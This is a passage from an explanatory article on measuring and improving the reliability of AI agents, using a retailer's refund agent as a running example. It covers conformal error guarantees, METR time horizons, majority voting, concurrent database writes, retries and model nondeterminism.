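4. Choose an acceptable error rate *α*. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. This is the threshold.
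5. For a new question, return as many of the top-ranked answers as the threshold allows.

With 99 calibration questions and *α* = 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If the most frequent answer was correct for at least 90 questions, the threshold is 1 and the user sees one answer. If it was correct for only 80, and the second most frequent was correct for another 15, the threshold is 2 and the user sees two answers.

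The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new question could be swapped with any calibration question without changing the joint distribution. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90. The probability that the returned answers include a correct one, called the method's coverage, is therefore at least 90%. This holds however good the model is, although a weaker model needs more answers to reach the same coverage.

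All ten answers may be wrong, however, so Mouzouni adds a "none of these" flag after the last answer in the ranking. The guarantee is then that the set includes either a correct answer or, if the model never produced one, the flag.

In tests with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, this guarantee held on five benchmarks. On three of them, the flag appeared on 72% to 90% of the questions, which is too often to be much use to a retailer. With a threshold of 2, the flag appears even when all ten answers agree and are correct, because there is no different answer to rank second.

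Mouzouni also reports how often the most frequent answer is right, which he calls the reliability level. For GPT-4.1 it was 94.6% on school mathematics (95% lower bound 92.9%), 83.4% on a broad knowledge test (80.6%) and 69.9% on programming (61.4%). The gap between the rate and its lower bound is widest for programming, which had only 82 calibration problems. These figures are more useful than the flagged sets, but they are essentially ordinary success rates and confidence bounds.

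Agreement among the ten answers doesn't prove that they are right. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, asking more times makes the wrong answer look more certain. Having a model approve each answer doesn't help much either. When GPT-4.1 judged each answer once, it approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong ones, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote them.

The experiments cover single answers. An agent that changes records is harder to test this way because the retailer can't issue the same refund ten times to see which amount comes up most often. It would have to run the agent on ten copies of the database and decide which final states count as the same answer.

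### When the guarantee fails

Exchangeability fails if the company picks its calibration cases by hand or updates the agent after calibration. It also fails if customers adapt, for instance by learning which complaints lead to a refund without further questions.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. Mouzouni calculates that with only 50 calibration questions, the true coverage has about an 11% chance of being below 85%. For a target error rate of *α* = 1%, the company needs at least 99 calibration questions, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list.

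Wrong labels in the calibration set can do more damage than any of this. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a conformal method that decides when a model should decline to answer a database question. The model writes 50 queries, and software groups those that return the same result. The model's confidence is the share of queries in the largest group, and the model withholds its answer if that share is below a threshold.

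To find the threshold, the method counts the wrong answers that would go out at each confidence level. A withheld answer counts as no error. The method then takes the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

Liu and colleagues used half of a benchmark's 508 questions for calibration. With *n* = 254 and *α* = 10%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

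The calibration labels came from the usual comparison with a reference query on the benchmark's own database. For two models, Liu and colleagues also had two SQL experts judge every distinct answer, without seeing the reference query or any earlier verdict. The experts agreed on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of cases. The table gives the share of all test questions for which a wrong answer was released, under three ways of judging the same results.

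| How answers were judged | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own database, as in calibration | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Stricter test on many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The method kept errors just under 10% by its own labels, as it was supposed to, but the experts put the real rate at 17% to 20%. The experts thought the wording of some questions was ambiguous, and they disagreed in their verdicts on others. Liu and colleagues tried nine ways of handling these cases, and the experts' figure was at least 6 percentage points above the reported one every time.

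A stricter grader accepts a query only if its results match those of the reference query on dozens of databases. It still penalizes correct answers when the reference is wrong. One reference query looks for a student called "timmothy ward" in lower case, but the database contains "Timmothy Ward", so it finds nobody. Another sorts fuel economy alphabetically because the values are stored as text, so it returns a Citroën as the most economical car instead of a Mazda.

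The stricter test underestimated one model's error rate and overestimated the other's. A company therefore can't assume that if a strict grader is wrong, it will overestimate the error rate.

The experts reviewed only two models, both specialized in SQL, on one benchmark, so the size of the error will differ elsewhere. The retailer could measure its own grader's error by having analysts judge a random sample of the calibration answers. The sample should include answers the grader accepted, because the experts also rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the stricter test.

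### Errors among the answers that go out

The 10% in this method is a share of all questions, including those the model declines, so the error rate among released answers can be higher. For example, if the limit is 5% of all questions and the model answers a quarter of them, the error rate among released answers can reach 5/25 = 20%.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues includes a case of this kind. With the limit set to 5%, XiYan-32B answered only 5% of the questions. By the stricter test, it gave wrong answers to 0.6% of all questions. That is far below the limit, but it means about 12% of the answers users would have seen were wrong.

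Sampling only released answers avoids this problem. If all 300 answers in a sample have no errors, the ordinary bound supports an error rate below 1% among released answers. The retailer needs a new sample each time it changes the confidence threshold, because the change alters which answers are released.

A stricter limit on released answers also means answering fewer questions. Suppose an agent would get 200 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the retailer wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. A perfect filter would release the 800 correct answers and could let through 42 wrong ones, so it would still have to withhold 158. In general, if *μ* is the agent's error rate without a filter, the share it has to withhold is at least

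(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

Liu and colleagues credit this lower limit to Kotte. Real filters also withhold correct answers, so the retailer's staff would have to handle more than 158 requests.

### Adding error limits across stages

Many guarantees cover only one stage of an agent's work. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025), for example, applies conformal methods to schema linking, in which a model picks the tables and columns it needs for a query. When the system detects a likely error, it declines or asks a person. Even with the right tables and columns, the model may still write a query that calculates the wrong thing.

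To get a limit for the whole process, the company can add the limits for its stages:

Pr[any stage fails] ≤ *α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₖ.

If choosing the tables fails on at most 5% of requests, writing the query on at most 5%, and reporting the result on at most 2%, then at most 12% of requests go wrong somewhere. Adding the rates is valid even if the stages tend to fail on the same requests. Multiplying the success rates gives a similar figure, 11.6%, but only if the stages fail independently. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities for agents that use the same model, because they often fail together.

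The limits must all refer to the same requests. If the first stage passes on only the 40% of requests it is confident about, the second stage may fail more often on those than it did in a test on all requests. Each stage also needs its own correct labels, so someone has to establish which tables and which final answers were right. The sum leaves out any mistake that no stage's test covers, such as a misread question.

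Adding up the error limits for each step is manageable for a fixed process with three stages, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, and the number of steps varies from run to run. To keep the total below 5% over 20 steps, the company would need a limit of 0.25% per step and at least 399 calibration cases for every kind of step. With a limit of 1% per step, the sum reaches 100% after 100 steps and no longer limits anything. Zhang notes that calibrating every step doesn't calibrate the whole run, and that research on combining such guarantees has only begun. For now, a company that wants an error rate for whole runs has to sample whole runs.

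## How reliability changes with the length of a task

Longer runs take more time and compute to sample, so one might instead calculate the success rate of a long task from the success rate of its steps. The simplest calculation assumes that a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the run. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*.

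*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to an agent that gets 99% of its steps right. The agent would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, it would need *p* = 0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999, or about one mistake in 10,000 steps. To keep the same completion rate on tasks ten times as long, it would have to make mistakes about a tenth as often.

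### Repairs, growing confusion and uneven tasks

Real agents violate all the assumptions in this calculation, and the violations push the success rate in different directions.

A checking loop lets an agent repair some of its mistakes. Dastidar extends his formula for such a loop to a chain of *n* steps by raising *p*′, the success rate per step after correction, to the power *n*. In his spreadsheet test, the loop removed about 15% of errors. If it did the same at every step, success over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 43%. To reach 90%, the agent would have to repair nine mistakes in ten. If the check also flagged 5% of correct steps and the agent spoiled a tenth of those, success would drop from 43% to 26%. Dastidar presents the benefit on long chains as a hypothesis, because his data don't test it cleanly.

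How much an agent can repair also depends on which steps go wrong. The retailer's agent can rerun a bad query, but it can't take back an email.

Some mistakes make later ones more likely. The later mistakes lower the success rate only if the agent could still have repaired the first one. If the first mistake already ruined the run, they can still increase the damage. The failure rate can also rise without an earlier mistake, because the agent has to keep track of more text. In either case, agents succeed less often on long tasks than the simple formula predicts from short ones.

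Tasks also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect when tasks are very long. Suppose half of the tasks have a failure rate of 0.5% per step and the other half 2%. Nearly all the long runs that succeed come from the easier half, so the average success rate falls more slowly with length than it would if all tasks had the same failure rate.

| Assumption | Success over 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
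|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps fail | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 1% fail, and the agent repairs 15% of mistakes | 92% | 43% | 18% |
| Failure rate rises from 0.5% at the start to 1.5% at step 100 and 2.5% at step 200 | 95% | 37% | 5% |
| Half the tasks fail at 0.5% per step, half at 2% | 88% | 37% | 19% |

Three of these agents have the same success rate on 100-step tasks, but their rates on 200-step tasks range from 5% to 19%. A company that has tested only 100-step tasks can't tell which of the three it has.

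### Measuring length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as actual tasks get longer. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs, since agents take very different numbers of steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

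Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate, is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, METR (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Both estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon at 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for those are often guesses.

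The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and curve. Without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, METR gets a 50% horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. In another check, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's results. The reason is that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks and lowers the 80% horizon.

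Uncertainty about the human times adds to this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes for the leading models' horizon to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data therefore support claims about the speed of progress better than claims about how long a task a given model can handle.

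The suite no longer measures the newest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where a task requires judgement. For example, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

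### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a single number might describe how an agent's success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumed a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon *T* is its half-life:

Pr[success] = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

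An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any success rate *q* is

*T* · ln(*q*) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 times it. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about three hours and 99% of tasks that take about nine minutes.

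Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR's more recent doubling time of about four months would shorten this delay to roughly two years.

Measured 80% horizons have mostly been shorter than this model predicts. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), they were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The GPT-5 figures in the table are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts.

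| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (0.32 if the failure rate is constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Just over 1 hour | About 0.1 |

The falling ratio may partly result from how the curves were fitted. METR best predicted results left out of the fit when it gave every model's curve the same steepness, which would make the ratio the same for all models. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. With such curves, Opus 4.6's ratio could be much closer to Ord's.

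Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that uses a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. It adds one parameter, *k*:

Pr[success] = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

With *k* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6. Models therefore succeed more often on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than they would at a constant failure rate. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, *k* = 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with a 99% horizon of nine minutes at a constant rate.

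But even that estimate isn't dependable. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and in an example from Ord, the 99% horizons from the two curves differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish them, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR's curves use whether each run succeeded, but not when it went wrong, so a falling failure rate doesn't mean that agents become more careful as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if each task had a constant failure rate. There is some evidence for such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed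 results on the rest.

If the retailer's long tasks are similarly divided, that division matters more than the exact shape of the curve, because staff can do the kinds of task that the agent always fails.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. This conflicts with a constant failure rate per minute of human time, under which a 30-minute task should be much harder than a 3-minute one. It also makes the nine-minute figure doubtful, since nine minutes falls within the range where difficulty hardly changed.

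### Horizons at work

A company's tasks are usually less tidy than METR's. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its agents do on its own research work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. The kind of work seems to affect reliability at least as much as its length.

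Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, based on benchmark scores, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. His ratios of 133 and 177 imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, but the exact ratios deserve little weight because the benchmark figure is an extrapolation. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks at work are impossible. This could matter a lot at the 80% level, because if more than a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, no agent has an 80% horizon.

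A large amount of work can consist of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, 10,000 refunds are 10,000 short tasks, and one failure doesn't affect the others. Finding out why a ledger and a bank statement disagree can be a long task, because each correction may reveal another discrepancy that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier ones.

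### Why long runs go wrong

An agent may fail a long task because one of the steps is hard, or because it makes a mistake on an easy one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

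Even models that were almost perfect on a single turn lost the correct total over many turns, though larger models kept it correct for more turns. Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the researchers varied how many of the earlier answers in the transcript were wrong. Models made more new mistakes when the transcript contained more old ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

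Larger models were no less prone to this effect. Models that reason before each answer were much less affected, so the result may apply only weakly to today's leading agents, most of which reason this way. The effect is still a reason to keep the running state outside the transcript where possible. For example, the retailer's agent could read the refunded total from the ledger before each payment instead of relying on a figure it wrote 40 steps earlier.

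Long conversations also reduce reliability, because the agent doesn't have the whole request at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than with the full instruction. Models that received all the pieces at once did almost as well as with the original wording, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several turns.

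The models' best results fell only a little, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. They tended to guess the missing details, propose a solution too early and then stick with it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but a 2026 model in BizAgentBench also did much better when the customer gave all the information in the first message.

That difference can't be attributed to length alone, since an agent that has to ask for facts may never ask for the right one. It does suggest that some tasks should start with a form that collects the order number, the fault and the preferred outcome, so that the agent has fewer chances to guess wrong.

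### Voting

If single steps aren't reliable enough, a company can run each one several times and take the majority answer. Suppose five attempts are independent and each is wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three are wrong:

C(5, 3) · 0.05³ · 0.95² + C(5, 4) · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

This assumes the worst case, in which the wrong attempts all agree. With 13 attempts, the same calculation gives about one error in a million.

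The *Six Sigma Agent* builds on this result. It divides a task into small actions, gives each action to several models, groups answers that mean the same and picks the largest group. If the vote is close, it collects more answers, up to 13. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent company Lyzr, report 3.4 errors per million actions, the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma, and a 14,700-fold improvement over a single agent.

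That factor equals an error rate of 5% divided by one of 3.4 in a million. Establishing the lower rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 880,000 independent actions without an error, each checked by a trustworthy grader.

The calculation also assumes that the copies' errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this by using different random seeds and sampling temperatures, and they recommend mixing models from different companies. But a different seed doesn't help if the question is misleading or the database is out of date. Suppose all copies fail together on 1% of inputs, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring its total error rate to 5%. Five votes then reduce the error rate from 5% to 1.06%, and 13 votes reduce it to 1.00%, but no number of votes can bring it below 1%. Over 100 steps, a shared error rate of 1% per step gives a success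 rate of 37%, the same as for the single agent at the start.

Mixing models may reduce shared errors but doesn't remove them, as *Taxi* showed with four models. Patel and colleagues also analyse correlated errors, but a company would have to measure the correlation on its own tasks before relying on the result. It could have several models answer questions with known answers and count how often they are wrong together.

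### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) shows that, under the right conditions, an LLM can use voting to complete a very long task without errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, got every move right.

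Each call to the model handled a single move. The model received the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, but none of the earlier transcript, so old mistakes couldn't influence it. The system collected answers until one was ahead of the others by a fixed number of votes, *k*. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these are often signs of faulty reasoning.

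If a single answer is right with probability *p*, all wrong answers agree and attempts are independent, the vote picks the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*).

For example, with *p* = 99.8% and *k* = 3, this is about 8 in a billion. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99%, whereas a single agent with the same *p* would make its first mistake after 500 moves on average. Requiring a lead of one more vote divides the error by about 500, so a longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

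The perfect run is also evidence that shared errors were rare. If all copies had made the same error on even one move in 100,000, the run would have contained about ten mistakes.

The puzzle has several properties that make this possible:

- A short description of the current position contains everything the next step needs.
- Each step has one correct answer, so the system can compare votes.
- Someone has already found a correct way to divide the task.
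- The vote takes place before anything irreversible happens.

Patel and colleagues similarly require that the correct output of each small action follow from its input alone. Matching each line of a bank statement to an order number meets this requirement fairly well, but deciding whether a customer with a leaking machine would prefer a refund or a replacement doesn't, because the input doesn't include the customer's preference.

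The division into steps also needs checking. If the plan for closing the month's accounts leaves out refunds paid in vouchers, the total will be wrong even though voting makes every remaining step more reliable. The better a task meets these conditions, the more likely it is that ordinary software could do it. For example, a few lines of code solve the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. Voting is most useful for steps that have a definite answer but are hard to program, such as reading an amount from a badly scanned invoice.

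If several copies of an agent vote on an action that changes records, they should vote on the proposed tool call, and the system should execute the chosen call only once. If five copies each issued a refund, the customer would receive it five times, unless the tool recognizes repeated requests.

### Why long tasks strain proofs

Proofs avoid the multiplication of error rates, but longer tasks make them harder because there are more possible sequences of tool calls to cover. The agent in τ-bench's shop has 15 tools. Even ignoring the calls' arguments and results, there are 15¹⁰ ≈ 577 billion possible sequences of ten calls and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of twenty, which is too many for any program to examine one by one.

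Proving an invariant avoids this growth because the proof works by induction. For rule 3, all histories with the same price and refunded total are equivalent. A rule that depends on more of the past has more cases to distinguish. If it matters which of 50 orders the agent has already refunded, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations. Solvers can often handle many combinations at once, but they are not guaranteed to finish in time.

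Someone also has to think of the invariant. Suppose the agent changes a delivery address in step 3 and sends a free replacement in step 40. The rules may allow each action, even though the two together let a fraudster receive the machine. A gate can block this combination only if someone has written a rule about it, and the number of combinations grows with the length of the task. Dantas and colleagues found that the runtime monitors in their survey give guarantees only for single steps or short stretches, and list safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. The proof for rule 3 covers whole runs, but only for what rule 3 prohibits.

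Goals are even harder to guarantee, because a gate can't achieve a goal by refusing steps, and it can even permit a step that makes the goal unreachable. In BizAgentBench's case of the account with a $20 minimum, a gate would have had to look ahead at which payments, refunds and corrections remained possible to ensure that the agent could still pay both bills on time. That search grows with each additional step.

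To prove that a program finishes, computer scientists usually find a quantity that must shrink until it reaches zero, such as the number of refunds left in a retailer's queue. This works if ordinary code goes through the queue and calls the agent once for each refund, with a time limit on each call. The retailer can then prove that the code will call the agent for every refund. If the model decides what to do next, it can repeat a search or stop early, so nothing guarantees that the queue will shrink.

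Retries offer a weaker assurance. If each attempt has at least a 60% chance of success, whatever happened before, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is at least 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%. The retailer would have to estimate the 60% from samples, recognize each failed attempt and undo its effects. Even a hundred retries would hardly help with the kind of task that GPT-5 failed every time, because each attempt's chance of success is close to zero.

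## Data, tools and models that change

The longer a task takes, the more likely a record is to change after the agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. The agent may also answer the same request differently an hour later, and its supplier may alter the model over the following weeks without renaming it.

### Two agents and one order

Suppose the customer with the leaking $260 coffee machine sends an email and opens a chat, and a different agent handles each. Both agents read a refunded total of zero, and each pays her $150. If each then saves the total it calculated, 0 + 150, the ledger shows $150 although $300 has gone out. Database engineers call this a lost update, because the second write erased the first. A further refund of $110 would still pass the gate, and the retailer would then have refunded $410 on a $260 machine.

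Both agents acted reasonably on the data they had, so a better model wouldn't prevent this. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about teams of coding agents. The software that coordinates these teams usually controls the order of their tasks but doesn't track which data each agent reads and writes. In one test, agents working in parallel finished about 40% sooner than agents working one after another, but their combined code had errors. A plan that also accounted for shared data produced correct code and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one after another.

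The retailer could lock the order as soon as one agent opens it, so that the other has to wait. But a model may think for minutes, and the lock would also keep staff out. It is more practical to let both agents work and check the total again at the moment of the write, in a single database statement:

```
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 150
WHERE id = 7731 AND refunded + 150 <= price;
```

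The database now locks the order only while it runs this statement. If two such statements arrive together, the second waits until the first has brought the total to $150, then changes nothing because a total of $300 would exceed the price. This provides the atomic check that the proof of rule 3 assumes. The money should go out only after the statement succeeds. If the payment then fails, the ledger total is too high until someone corrects it, which is safer than a total that is too low.

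### Which changes should stop an action

Many systems use a simpler check. Each record has a version number that rises with every change, and a write goes through only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read it. This check would block the refund even if a colleague had only added a note about the packaging.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They defined 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access, and paired changes that make the action unsafe with changes that don't matter. Three small open models proposed 3,456 actions, which the researchers saved and replayed under each kind of check. They also ran scripted proposals on a real PostgreSQL database and made the other change at the worst possible moment. The table shows the results of the scripted test, with 3,520 decisions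 per check.

| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| The safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record during check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

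Safe completions include cases where the other writer had already produced the right result. The checks ranked in the same order on the models' saved proposals.

The 45.5% for a separate check reflects the forced timing. When other writers acted at random moments, a separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because the gap between check and write was short. Blocked work was still a problem. In the busiest setting, where 70% of changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts when the database checked the safety conditions and 33.5% when it checked the version.

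Checking the conditions works only if someone has written down the right ones. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't cover, and all five got past the condition check every time. The version check blocked three. In one of the other two, an agent deletes a file that another job has just started to use, and only a different table records that use. Adding a condition about that table helped if the job had already saved its entry. If the job was saving it at that moment, all 100 deletions still went through. The deletions stopped only when the agent and the job both had to lock the same row first. The retailer would have a similar problem if a customer's bank reversed the original payment while the agent was refunding it.

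Software should also store the version number, because a model may misstate it. Phi-4-mini wrote a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. If the record's version had meanwhile advanced to that number, the check passed and an unsafe write followed.

The message an agent receives after an action is blocked affects what it does next. When agents learned only that the record's version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy, they retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried it in 1.6%. These agents used small models, and stronger ones may need less help.

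### When a run stops halfway

Suppose the agent sends a $150 refund and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The customer may get the money twice if the agent sends the request again, or nothing if it doesn't. Payment services handle this with an idempotency key, a unique label on each request. When a key arrives a second time, the service returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

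When ordinary programs retry a request, they repeat it exactly, including the key that lets the service recognize a repeat. A restarted agent writes the request from scratch, and if the model also makes up the key, the service treats it as a new refund. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that all ten agents restored to a point before a payment paid again, while none of ten did without a restore. Mraz and colleagues therefore want software to derive the key from the task's own identifier. The software still has to distinguish a repeated refund from a second, intended one, which is difficult if the restarted agent asks for $140 instead of $150.

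A database can recover from a crash by repeating the steps in its log, because the same steps on the same data give the same result. A model may choose different steps the second time, so Zhang rules out this kind of recovery for changes that an agent composes. Mraz and colleagues propose saving every model output and tool result so that a restarted run can read them up to the point of failure. This restores the agent's earlier decisions, but the records they were based on may have changed since.

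The alternative is to undo the steps already taken. The retailer can reverse an entry in its own ledger, but often it can only compensate by taking a second action that offsets the first. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces this idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into short ones and gives each an operation to undo its effects. An agent whose prompt only tells it to recover has to infer from its transcript what to undo. A safer design has software record the compensating action when the original one runs.

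A sent email can't be taken back, only followed by a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message that follows a mistaken notification. But a customer who has read "Your $260 refund is on its way" may have ordered another machine before the correction arrives. The retailer's software should therefore hold the email until the ledger entry and the payment have both succeeded.

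Undoing one agent's work is harder when other agents are active. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the steps that undo it may have to be coordinated with the other agents' actions. For example, a second agent might tell the customer that $110 remains refundable, based on a refund that the first agent then cancels. The database rolls the refund back, but the $110 figure stays in the second agent's transcript, which no lock covers.

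### The same request, a different answer

The same request can lead to different actions even if no record changes. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why.

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary double precision,

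(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

The same prompt can produce different text because a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on how busy the server is. With a different batch size, the chip divides up the sums differently, which slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may be selected, and all the text after it can differ. A common explanation is instead that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in random order and so add numbers in random order. But Thinking Machines points out that the calculations a model uses to generate text normally give exactly the same result when repeated on the same batch.

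In a test with the open model Qwen3-235B, 1,000 identical requests for text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". For the retailer's agent, the near tie could be between offering a refund and a replacement.

The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. But it slows the model down. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. A company that runs its own model can make this change, but one that uses a hosted model depends on the supplier to make it. For audits, Zhang therefore recommends saving the model's outputs instead of planning to run it again.

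When a model always gives the same output for the same input, failures are easier to reproduce, but the answer can still be wrong. A model that misreads "last order" will misread it the same way every time. Taking a majority vote over five attempts would no longer help, because all five would be identical. A slightly different wording may still get a different answer.

### New behaviour under an old name

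Over weeks, the supplier may change the model or the software around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes that made its coding agent worse while the model names stayed the same:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on April 7.
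- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

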